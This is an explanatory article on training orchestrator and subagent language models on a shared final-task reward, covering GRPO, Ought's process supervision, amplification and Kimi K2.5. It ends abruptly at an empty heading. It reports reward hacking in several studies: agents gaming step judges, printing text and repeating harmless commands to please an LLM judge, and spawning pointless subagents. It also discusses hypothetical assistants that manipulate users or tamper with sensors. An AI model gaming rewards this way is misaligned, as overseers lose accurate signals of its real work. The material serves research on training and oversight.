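# Training orchestrator and subagent models together on the final task reward

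## How orchestrators and subagents are trained

Some AI systems divide a task among several language models or several copies of one model. One of them, the orchestrator, receives the task, splits it into subtasks and writes the final answer. The others, the subagents, each carry out one subtask and return a result. Developers use this design for web research, programming and other work that is too large for one model to handle in one run. Researchers also call the orchestrator a planner, main agent or lead agent, and they often call subagents workers or executors.

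Developers can improve a system of orchestrators and subagents by writing better instructions, without changing the models. They can also train each model on its own job, with its own tests. Or they can let the whole system attempt a task, check only whether the final answer is right, and use that result to train every model that took part. With this last option, developers don't have to define a good result for each subtask, but they also can't tell from the final result what each model has learned to do.

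### One question, from brief to answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, the text a model can take in at once, because the system cuts off anything past 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then writes a brief for each subagent. In one brief, it might assign ten of the companies, ask for names with a link to the page where each appears, and recommend the companies' own filings as sources.

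Each subagent has its own context window, which holds its brief and what it finds but none of the other subagents' work. It searches, reads, looks for gaps, searches again, and returns a report far shorter than the material it draws on. The orchestrator reads the reports, decides whether to send out more subagents, and writes the answer. In Anthropic's system, another agent then adds the citations. A rollout is one complete attempt, including everything the subagents wrote.

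Anthropic says a single agent failed the board-member question because it searched slowly, one step at a time. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Some of that gain may come from using more tokens. Multi-agent runs used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

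Because the subagents work in isolation, their results depend heavily on the brief. An early version of the system used briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic addressed such faults mainly by prompting the orchestrator to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Training addresses the same problem by changing the models' weights, the numbers that determine what they write.

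### Learning from the final result

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many scored attempts at a task, and training shifts its weights so that text from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a well-known example with a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for a correct final answer and for following the required output format, but not for the reasoning in between. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers chose not to use a neural network to grade these tasks because they had seen models learn to get higher scores from such graders without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking.

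The alternative to rewarding the outcome is process supervision, which judges each step or subtask on its own merits. The research organisation Ought proposed building whole systems that way. Process supervision requires knowing what a good step looks like. When Anthropic evaluated its research system, it had no list of correct steps to check runs against, because two runs could reach the same answer through quite different searches. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for rewarding the outcome. A checker can compare the orchestrator's final answer with a known answer, but it has nothing to compare a subtask's result with.

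A score of 1 or 0 does not yet determine how far to move the weights, because a success on an easy question is weaker evidence of good work than a success on a hard one. An older method, proximal policy optimization, deals with this by training a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same question several times and compares the rollouts with one another. The advantage of rollout *i* is

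A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

where r_i is that rollout's own score. Suppose a system attempts one question four times and only the first attempt ends in a right answer. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The first rollout lies 0.75 above the mean and the others lie 0.25 below it. The average of the squared differences is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing by that gives the successful rollout an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58.

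Training then makes the text of the first rollout more likely and the text of the other three less likely, in proportion to those numbers. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability very far in one update. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have received 0.58 and the failure −1.73, so an attempt with the rarer result affects the update more. If all four succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

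The figures above follow the definition in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the standard deviation by averaging the squared differences over the whole group. Dividing their sum by one less than the group's size would give 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Groups in practice are larger than four. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* uses eight rollouts per group, *DeepSeek-R1* uses sixteen, and *DeepSeekMath* uses sixty-four.

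With an outcome reward, every token in an output gets the same advantage. If a model makes a bad start and then recovers, training reinforces the bad start along with the recovery. The useless parts should turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel out, but only over many rollouts.

### Three arrangements

A developer can train each model on its own task and assemble the system afterwards. The subagent might practise on search questions for which someone has already listed the relevant documents, and the orchestrator on examples of good plans. Each task then needs its own data and test, and the models never adapt to each other. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* that a model which writes solutions usually learned to answer alone, so it never adjusted to the evaluator that checks it.

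In orchestrator-only training, the whole system runs and a checker scores the result, but only the orchestrator's weights change. *E³-Orch* (2026) treats its frozen subagents as part of the environment, like a search engine. Its reward is higher for better results and for well-formed, executable plans, and lower when the plans cost more to carry out. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls this regime the cheapest and the most common in practice; Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model is its best-documented industrial example. Because the subagents aren't trained, one that searches badly won't improve, and the orchestrator can only learn to work around it.

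Joint training updates the orchestrator and the subagents from the same rollouts. Mo and colleagues use about the simplest method, shared credit. They score the final answer, compute each rollout's advantage against its group, and copy that advantage to every subagent run inside the rollout. If each of the four rollouts above has three subagents, the group contains sixteen runs, four by the orchestrator and twelve by subagents. The four runs in the successful rollout each receive an advantage of 1.73, and the other twelve each receive −0.58. Even a subagent that found the decisive document gets −0.58 if its rollout failed, which is why much later work tries to estimate each agent's contribution.

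It is hard to say how much joint training improves on training each role separately. Mo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model as both orchestrator and subagent, and compared it with the same model trained as a single agent. The two-role system scored 42.60% against 32.16% on GAIA-text, a set of 103 questions for AI assistants, 33.00% against 30.14% on WebWalkerQA, and 63.64% against 56.22% on FRAMES. These results compare having subagents with not having them, and the study did not include a system whose roles were trained separately.

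Zeng and colleagues trained small models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. In one of their workflows, an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write candidate solutions and a synthesiser produces the final answer. With separate weights for each role, training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter version's score on mathematics from 32.1% to 55.5%. They then took a model trained alone on whole problems and put it in every role of the same workflow, without further training, and it matched or beat the jointly trained system.

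The exception was a workflow in which an evaluator can send a solution back for revision. The evaluator learned to return unfinished attempts, and the generator trained with it learned to complete them on the next turn. A model trained alone did not learn this. Joint training therefore seems to help when one role's best behaviour depends on what the other does next. But the evidence is limited. Each configuration had only one training run, the workers all tackled the same problem, whereas research subagents would divide it up, and the model trained alone had practised the entire task, which is broader than a subagent's job.

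### One set of weights or several

Joint training can use separate models, which Mo and colleagues call "multi-agent-multi-model", or one model in several roles, which they call "multi-agent-in-one-model". With one model, a system prompt sets the model's role, and training it as orchestrator or as subagent updates the same weights. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also uses one shared policy with a different prompt for each role.

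A single shared model is more convenient because it needs only one engine to generate text during training, while a system with K separately trained subagents needs K + 1. Hong and colleagues favour separate models, arguing that planning and tool use involve different kinds of data, so sharing weights hinders specialisation.

Zeng and colleagues ran a related comparison, between roles that share weights and roles that have separate adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen base model) instead of separate models. Separate adapters learned faster than shared weights and usually reached a higher peak. Much of the gap came from how the training procedure weighted the roles. It averaged over the tokens of each output, which gave roles with short outputs, such as the evaluator, more than an even share of the update, so the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. After the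 researchers reweighted the roles, shared weights matched separate adapters in speed and peak, and then declined in the same way.

When the orchestrator and subagent share weights, a training update based on the orchestrator's text can also change how the subagent behaves. Accuracy figures do not capture this effect, and earlier tests of the subagent may no longer be valid after the update.

### What "end to end" means here

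When an orchestrator and a subagent are trained together, a gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) can't flow from the final answer back through the subagent's report and into the subagent. Papers often still call this training end to end, which in an ordinary neural network means using the error at the output to work out, layer by layer, how to adjust every weight. That works because layers pass each other numbers, which can change by tiny amounts. The orchestrator and subagent pass each other text, and the model picks each word from a set of separate options, so a word can't change by a tiny amount.

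The derivation by Mo and colleagues shows what happens instead. The probability of a whole rollout is a product: the probability of each piece of text the agents wrote, given what the writer had read up to then, times the probability of each response from a search tool. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The tool responses drop out, because the model did not generate them. Leaving aside clipping and averaging, the update is then

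advantage × (gradients for the orchestrator's own text + gradients for each subagent's own text)

Each term in the brackets concerns the text one agent wrote, with the text it received held fixed. The agents share only the advantage. Hong and colleagues run the orchestrator and subagent on separate servers. The orchestrator's server writes its rewards to a shared database, the subagent's server reads them, and no gradient passes between the servers.

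"End to end" therefore means training all the agents on one shared reward. If a badly worded brief causes a rollout to fail, nothing in the update identifies the wording as the cause. The orchestrator can learn to avoid such wording only because rollouts with better briefs succeed more often.

### What a component is supposed to do

A component specification says what one model should do in terms that can be checked without running the rest of the system. For example, a subagent's specification might be "Return every relevant source, with quotations." A tester can run the subagent alone on fifty questions whose relevant documents are already known, count the documents it missed, and compare its quotations with the originals. "Do whatever makes the final answer right" doesn't qualify as a component specification, because the same report might help one orchestrator and mislead another, so the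 subagent can only be tested by running the whole system.

When each model trains on its own task, its specification can serve as its training target. When only the orchestrator trains, the subagent doesn't change after testing, but the orchestrator may learn to send it briefs unlike any in the test. When both models train together on an outcome reward, the specification is no longer part of the target. The subagent may still learn to return every relevant source if that produces right answers. It may equally learn to confidently return a single name, because the orchestrator it trained with handles one candidate better than six. In that case, final answers would improve, but the subagent would fail the old test.

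Mo and colleagues describe the subagent to the orchestrator as a tool that searches the web for specific missing information and does not take on vague or speculative subtasks. Nine tenths of the reward depends on the final answer and one tenth on whether the agents' tool calls work, so no part of it directly measures whether the subagent found the missing information. The subagent's prompt contains both its subtask and the user's original question, and the accuracy reward depends on the answer to that question. Including the question improved results substantially, and the researchers think this is because it guides the subagent towards what the user wanted.

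The orchestrator's job is no better defined. In some of the rollouts that Mo and colleagues examined, it identified a fault in a subagent's report, then dropped the objection and sent the search in the wrong direction. They suspect this happened because reports reach the orchestrator as if they were messages from the user, and the model may tend to go along with a user. Checking reports was part of the orchestrator's job, but failing to do so could lower the reward only when the final answer was wrong.

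Training a system on its final answer makes it hard to tell which runs deserve credit. Of the sixteen runs in the group of four rollouts, some may have helped produce a correct answer, while others were only part of a rollout that succeeded. It can also be unclear what job each component has learned to do, because the reward may favor behavior that differs from the component's written description.

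## Ought's proposal to supervise every subtask

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people can understand, and train each step by judging it directly. Never training any component on the final answer is one way to keep each component's job clear.

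Ought's example of a question-answering system resembles an orchestrator with subagents. In the version Ought preferred, one network turns a question into search queries, another extracts the relevant passages from the results, and a third condenses long answers into short ones. Each network learns from human demonstrations of its own task or human feedback on it. At the opposite extreme, a developer trains a single network to map questions to answers and judges it only by whether the answers are right. WebGPT, an OpenAI system, falls between the two because it learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

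Splitting a system into named parts doesn't ensure that each part does what its name suggests. Ought makes this point with MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks, the "dynamics" network, predicts the next state of the game from the current state and a move. Training adjusts all three networks together to maximise reward and to be consistent with one another, so the dynamics network only has to produce numbers that the other two can use, and those numbers need not represent the game in any form a person could recognise.

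Ought was also building Elicit, a research assistant, on the same lines. Elicit chained search, summarisation and classification steps to review scientific literature, and its developers generally avoided training the whole chain on outcome data. About 1,500 people a month were using it when Ought described its progress in 2021.

### Two arguments for judging the process

Ought's first argument is that supervising subtasks would make AI more useful for work whose results take a long time to appear. Nobody can score a forecast about the 2050s until then, and much government policy and some research are similarly slow to evaluate. AI trained on outcomes will therefore improve fastest on tasks with quick results, which Ought says include holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations. If people can break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, they can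 provide demonstrations and feedback for the short ones, so training doesn't have to wait for the final result.

This works only if people can recognise good work on each short task and good work on all of them adds up to a good answer. Without an outcome, developers can't test the second condition directly. The argument also has little force in the settings where developers have tried joint training so far. Mo and colleagues had outcomes to train on because their questions had known answers.

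The second argument is about safety. An outcome measure only approximates what people want and can't fully distinguish good results from those that only look good. Ought expects that as systems become more capable, some will be able to raise the measure more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. A component that developers built for a known role and trained on how well it fills that role gets no reward for such tampering or corruption.

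*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact version of this argument. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise its user's total satisfaction over months. The assistant can raise its score by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still nudge the user, but the later rise in satisfaction adds nothing to the reward for the nudge, so training doesn't select for it. MONA, a later training method, uses approval of single actions in a similar way. Rating actions separately protects against effects that play out over time, but not against a single step that fools whoever is judging it.

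Ought did not expect developers to adopt process supervision just because it was safer. It thought end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any one metric. A developer starts with a sensible division of labour, measures the whole system's performance, and adjusts the parts to improve it. Soon the parts no longer make sense on their own. Ought called this an attractor, a state that is hard to leave once entered, and pointed to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones.

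Ought hoped that process supervision could be an attractor too. If one component proposed changing some weights to improve overall results, another would reject the change for blurring the roles of the parts. A reader who replied to Ought's post asked why the people maintaining a system would install such a rule when they face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The reader thought low cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to survive. For example, the maker of a robot arm can use a general vision network that someone else has already paid to train, as long as it passes its results on in a standard form. This seems the better argument, but it holds only while training costs more than use, and a developer can still fine-tune the bought parts together afterwards.

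### Amplification and AI services

Much of this goes back to Paul Christiano's amplification proposal, which uses decomposition to produce training data. A person with a hard question splits it into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. The next round starts with the improved model, which can help with harder questions. In the idealised limit, known as HCH, a person consults copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and no copy spends more than a short time on its part. The proposal assumes that people can break long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own, an assumption called factored cognition.

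Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, comprehensive AI services, also divides the work, but for a different purpose. Drexler pictured many bounded services, each with a defined task, instead of one general agent that pursues goals across every domain. A translation service and a chip-design service might both exceed human ability without either having a role outside its task. Ought places the proposal between process and outcome supervision because the services have clear roles in the larger system, but each is trained on its own results.

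The proposals therefore make different assumptions about training. In Ought's proposal, people judge how a component does its job. In amplification, the model imitates an answer that a person assembled from smaller answers, so the quality of the target depends on how well the person split the question. Drexler's services can use any internal method that scores well on their own task. A developer could still write a specification for such a service and test it alone, because it is trained on its own score rather than the whole system's. All of these proposals keep a separate score for each component in some form, and joint training on the final answer removes it.

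### Supervising the decomposition itself

A designer can fix the subtasks in advance, or the system can choose them as it runs. Ought prefers to let large systems choose, and doesn't treat this as a special difficulty: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." Choosing subtasks is most of an orchestrator's job, and it's much harder to supervise than a search or a summary.

Someone would have to judge a plan before any subagent carries it out. This is manageable for the question about board members of technology companies, because a supervisor can check that the briefs cover every company, that no two overlap, and that each names a suitable source. The plan in Ought's own example is harder to judge. A person wonders whether to take iron supplements, so the process finds candidate papers, drops those that aren't randomised trials or analyses of such trials, drops those with a high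 risk of bias, and combines what remains. If nothing remains, it relaxes the question and searches again. These filters might remove the only studies of people with that person's condition, and a supervisor who hasn't read the papers can't tell whether they do.

Uesato and colleagues describe the same drawback more generally. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the finished layouts. A supervisor who judged the steps instead would need detailed knowledge of chip design. Process supervision can't easily train a system to do more than its supervisors understand, unless they also get help.

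Each of the obvious shortcuts for judging a plan has a drawback. A supervisor who waits for the subagents' reports and rates the plan by the quality of the final answer is again rewarding the outcome. Imitating plans written by experts avoids this, but it penalises good plans that no expert wrote. The supervisor can also split the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether any subquestion is missing and whether each can be answered without the others, but that split is itself a decomposition that needs checking. Amplification does not remove this regress, and relies on each round's judge being slightly better than the last.

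### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The first evidence on process and outcome supervision came from school mathematics, where a solution has written steps and a final number. These early experiments used far weaker models than current ones, and each model worked alone, without subagents. The experiments are still useful because they measured reasoning errors separately from wrong answers.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For process supervision, the model imitated complete solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, it repeated several rounds of writing 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that ended in the right number. Human raters then marked any wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

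The researchers also trained separate reward models, which score solutions and can pick the best of the 96 at test time. One kind learned from final answers alone, and the other from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
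| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarding right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarding a high reward-model score | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two training methods had similar final-answer accuracy, but rewarding answers needed at most four tokens of human labelling per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Their reasoning differed more. For example, one outcome-trained solution got the number of face masks right after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace error rates are noisy, however, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. In the first two rows, counting only the mistakes that both raters saw gives 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for outcome training, while counting those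 that either saw gives 18.0% and 31.7%.

The reward model in the last row of the table was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its training labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In web research, a subagent can easily get the right name by guessing or by relying on an unreliable page.

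Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels picked one of many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a process-trained reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained one and 61.3% for majority voting.

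The two large reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers ran a more controlled test with smaller ones. They used the large process-trained model in place of human labellers and trained the small models on identical solutions, with either a label for each step or a single verdict on the whole solution. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why Uesato's team had seen so little difference in final answers, since a small amount of step labelling performed about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling. They attribute the advantage to credit assignment. When most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, knowing that an attempt failed is much less informative than knowing where the first error is.

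OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called the result a "negative alignment tax" because the method it considered safer also performed better, at least in mathematics. But the experiment trained only the models that choose between solutions. The model writing the solutions received no reward, so it could not learn to write solutions that those models would score highly.

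### Step rewards since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek did train the model that writes the solutions. It rejected both judges that score reasoning steps and judges that score final answers because it was concerned about reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the judge takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two more of its reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, or whether an intermediate step is correct.

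These two reasons concern process supervision itself, whereas reward hacking can happen with any learned judge, including one that sees only the result. DeepSeek did use learned judges for general requests, where it had no rule to check answers against. It used them only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps, because training against them for longer risked reward hacking.

*Stop Summation* (2025) shows how models can hack a step judge. If a solution's value is the sum of its step scores, a model can raise the total by adding steps that score well, and the trained model learned to keep thinking instead of attempting the solution. Another way of averaging the scores put longer solutions at a disadvantage, and the model learned to put everything into one enormous step, which left a step-by-step judge nothing to compare. The paper proposes valuing a solution by its worst step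 instead of the sum. That helped, but training still collapsed at training step 365 in a run where the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores.

Labels are also difficult to get. Human annotation is expensive, so developers often estimate a step's quality by letting the model continue from it several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) gives Math-Shepherd as an early example. The resulting score measures whether the step tends to lead to success, and a lucky guess can do that as well as a sound argument. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out a similar problem with agents: it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers fall back on eventual outcomes. A developer who grades each subagent's report by whether the final answer was right is also relying on the outcome, even though every subtask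 gets its own grade.

Some recent work replaces the learned judge with a program where possible. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for programming and command-line tasks. The agent explores the task and writes a plan, then carries it out. A language model translates the plan into stages, each with a condition that should hold when the stage is finished. Code, partly in the proof language Lean, checks the conditions that are precise enough, and a language model judges the rest.

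Each rollout gets an outcome reward of 1 or −1. A stage adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, depending on whether its condition held. The possible rewards for a step are therefore:

- 1.5 in a completed stage of a successful rollout, and 0.5 in an uncompleted one
- −0.8 in a completed stage of a failed rollout, and −1.2 in an uncompleted one

A pointless tool call, such as repeating the same command, lowers its step's reward to −1 or less even if the rollout succeeds. The stage and tool-call rewards apply only to groups in which every rollout failed or at least three quarters succeeded. In other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward.

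Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout failed. In such a group, Wang and colleagues compare each step with the steps from the same stage in the other rollouts. Suppose half of those steps belong to completed stages and none is a pointless call. Steps in completed stages get a reward of −0.8 and the others get −1.2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are 1 and −1. The update therefore favours the rollouts that completed this stage, even though they all failed in the end. The researchers kept the stage reward small so the agent would gain little by gaming it. But when all the outcomes are the same, dividing by the standard deviation scales the stage reward back up to full size, which risks restoring that incentive.

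They compared this method with outcome-only GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, outcome-only training raised the score for about 15 steps, but nearly all of the gain was gone by step 20. With the combined rewards, the score rose steadily from 44.0% to 56.0% over 30 steps. When the researchers removed the penalty for pointless calls, the score reached only 49.4%. The agent had learned to earn reward from the language-model judge by printing text and repeating harmless commands, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training.

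These were short runs on one model, and outcome-only training might have done better with other settings. Still, they are evidence that step rewards can help an agent learn when code checks part of the work, and that an agent will exploit a model that judges the rest. However, Wang and colleagues use only the outcome reward to train everything the agent writes while planning. They therefore supervise the stages but not the choice of stages, which Ought described as just another subtask.

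### Problems that resist factoring

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks many problems don't break into small independent pieces. He accepts that some do, since assembly lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products divide production well. But anyone who relies on decomposition to make advanced AI safe needs it to work for nearly every problem, because a single subproblem that people can't break down is enough to block the solution to the whole problem.

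His evidence comes mainly from human organisations. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to share the faults of ordinary ones. He thinks most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so good intentions don't remove those faults. He also cites a relay experiment by Ought that went badly, in which programmers worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes each and passed their notes to the next person. His other examples include a business owner working with a lawyer, where much of the difficulty is explaining what one person knows to the other.

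Wentworth adds a danger that grows with the number of agents. An agent deep in the tree may ignore its subtask and report, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the agent above finds the argument convincing, it passes the message up. Even if no agent intends it, the messages that reach the top of a very large tree are those most likely to be passed on, whether or not they are true.

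An engineer who shares his doubts argued from experience that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding of the task largely overlaps. A fault in the device's laser may be easiest to fix in the software, or may not need fixing once someone realises that the customer wanted something slightly different. If the same work were divided among a hundred people with a tenth of the time each, nobody would know enough to notice these solutions.

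Defenders of factoring answer that copies of an AI model, unlike office workers, have no careers or departments to protect. They add that a developer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a human organisation has to train each new person. Wentworth grants that last point, but thinks researchers should test it with people before relying on it. He is less persuaded by the argument from scale, that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate 2^100 agents, far beyond any human institution. Human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he sees no reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes. One defender had predicted before the relay that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problem, because explaining an idea takes so long, and would have been more hopeful with thirty.

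Another dispute is over why credit assignment is hard. Economists often attribute the inefficiency of organisations to members with different interests, who distort the record of who contributed what. On that view, copies that share one goal should avoid most of this inefficiency. Wentworth replies that coordination was still hard in start-ups of about twenty people where almost everyone wanted the company to succeed, because it is difficult to know which work was useful even when nobody lies about it. If he is right, giving an orchestrator and its subagents the same reward removes their reason to compete, but they still won't know which work was useful.

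None of this evidence comes from trained AI systems, and a web research orchestrator needs much less than Wentworth demands of a general safety strategy, because it only has to divide the questions it receives. But a result from Mo and colleagues resembles the engineer's complaint on a small scale. Their subagents benefited from seeing the user's original question, because the brief alone had left out something they needed.

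## Kimi K2.5, where only the orchestrator is trained

A developer who can't tell which subagent's work was useful can train only the orchestrator. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the system of orchestrator and subagents Agent Swarm, and the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

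### One trained role

The orchestrator has tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two for delegation. One creates a subagent, for which the orchestrator writes a name and a system prompt setting out the subagent's role, capabilities and boundaries. The other gives an existing subagent a task, which the orchestrator also writes. The orchestrator can start several tasks at once, and each subagent sends back a single message.

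The subagents run on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from partway through its development. The orchestrator attempts a task several times, deciding in each attempt whether and when to delegate and how to divide the work. Moonshot then scores the results and updates the orchestrator using only the text the orchestrator wrote. It treats the subagents' reports as observations, like results from a search engine.

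Moonshot calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0 and 0 get advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If each rollout has three subagents, the group contains four orchestrator runs and twelve subagent runs, and only the orchestrator runs affect the weights.

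Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents to save computing power, then switched to larger ones. After learning to brief small models, the orchestrator had to adapt to more capable ones.

Moonshot wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. Some require searching many independent sources, some require several lines of reasoning whose results are combined late, and some involve long documents or bulk downloads. The prompts don't include instructions to delegate.

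### Ambiguous credit and unstable training

One of Moonshot's two reasons for not training the subagents too is that the final result is poor evidence of how well any particular subagent did. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the answer can be right even if some subagents did their jobs badly, and wrong even if some did them well. Shared credit would give every subagent the rollout's advantage however well it did, and Moonshot avoids this by never updating the subagents.

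The orchestrator's reward still depends on whether the subagents succeed. Suppose a question needs three facts, the orchestrator writes a faultless brief for each, and each subagent finds its fact 70% of the time. All three succeed in only about 34% of rollouts, so most rollouts fail despite the faultless briefs. Over many rollouts, good briefs should still get a higher average reward than bad ones, which fail even more often, but the noise slows learning. Once the briefs are as good as they can be, rewording them won't make these subagents succeed more often.

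In Moonshot's BrowseComp test, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. If training rollouts had similar proportions, training only the orchestrator left nearly all of their steps out of the update.

Moonshot also keeps the subagents fixed because training both roles at once is unstable. A brief that used to work may fail because the subagents now respond to it differently, and the subagents receive briefs unlike those they have just learned to handle. A fixed subagent keeps producing the same range of reports from the same brief, as long as its tools and sources don't change, so what the orchestrator learned earlier still applies.

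This argument is plausible, but Moonshot doesn't present a joint training run that became unstable. It reports that accuracy rose smoothly under its own method, but accuracy might also have risen smoothly under joint training. Results from experiments on much smaller models are mixed. Mo and colleagues trained both roles together, and their system beat a single agent. Zeng and colleagues' jointly trained systems improved at first and then declined. A direct test would compare fixed and trained subagents in the same system, as Hong and colleagues did.

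### A reward with two temporary bonuses

The orchestrator's reward in *Kimi K2.5* has three terms:

r_PARL = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The performance term, r_perf, scores the final result. r_parallel adds a bonus for creating subagents, and r_finish adds one for the subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the bonuses count, but Moonshot publishes neither their values nor the exact formulas for the bonuses. Moonshot calls r_parallel an "instantiation reward" and says it encourages the creation of subagents, whether or not they save time, although Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup over working serially.

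The bonus for creating subagents addresses serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing all the work itself. Early in training, its briefs to subagents are probably poor, so delegating may fail more often than working alone, and training then makes delegation rarer. Once few rollouts include delegation, training has little chance to reinforce better briefs. Moonshot calls this a local optimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a larger change would improve it. The bonus keeps the orchestrator delegating long enough to get better at it.

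But an orchestrator can earn that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. It added r_finish so that the orchestrator earns the full reward only if the subtasks are also completed. This should discourage impossible subtasks, but not trivial ones. Moonshot doesn't explain how it decides that a subtask is complete, and Zhang interprets r_finish as requiring only that every subagent reaches the end of its run. On that reading, an orchestrator could earn the whole bonus by starting ten subagents that each look up today's date.

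An example with invented weights shows why the bonuses can't be permanent. Let λ₁ and λ₂ both be 0.2, and let each bonus range from 0 to 1. On a hard question, all four rollouts give wrong answers. In three of them the orchestrator works alone and scores 0. In the fourth it starts ten subagents with trivial tasks, they all finish, and it scores 0.4. The average is 0.1, so the fourth rollout gets an advantage of 0.3 and the others get −0.1. The update therefore makes pointless delegation more likely. A right answer would have earned 1, so the bonuses can't outweigh success in this example, but they are the only training signal on questions that no rollout answers correctly.

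Moonshot therefore gradually lowers both weights to zero during training. The bonuses encourage exploration at the start, and by the end only the final result counts. In the example, all four rollouts would then score 0 and cause no update.

Annealing removes the reward for pointless delegation, but the orchestrator may continue to delegate pointlessly. A subagent that doesn't affect the answer doesn't lower r_perf, so training does little to discourage creating it. A result from *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, would fit this explanation. K2.5 had more subagents running at once, on average, than any other model tested, but running them in parallel saved it proportionally no more time than it saved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used slightly fewer. The test didn't examine the cause, which could equally be subagents waiting for one another or repeating work.

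### Counting critical steps

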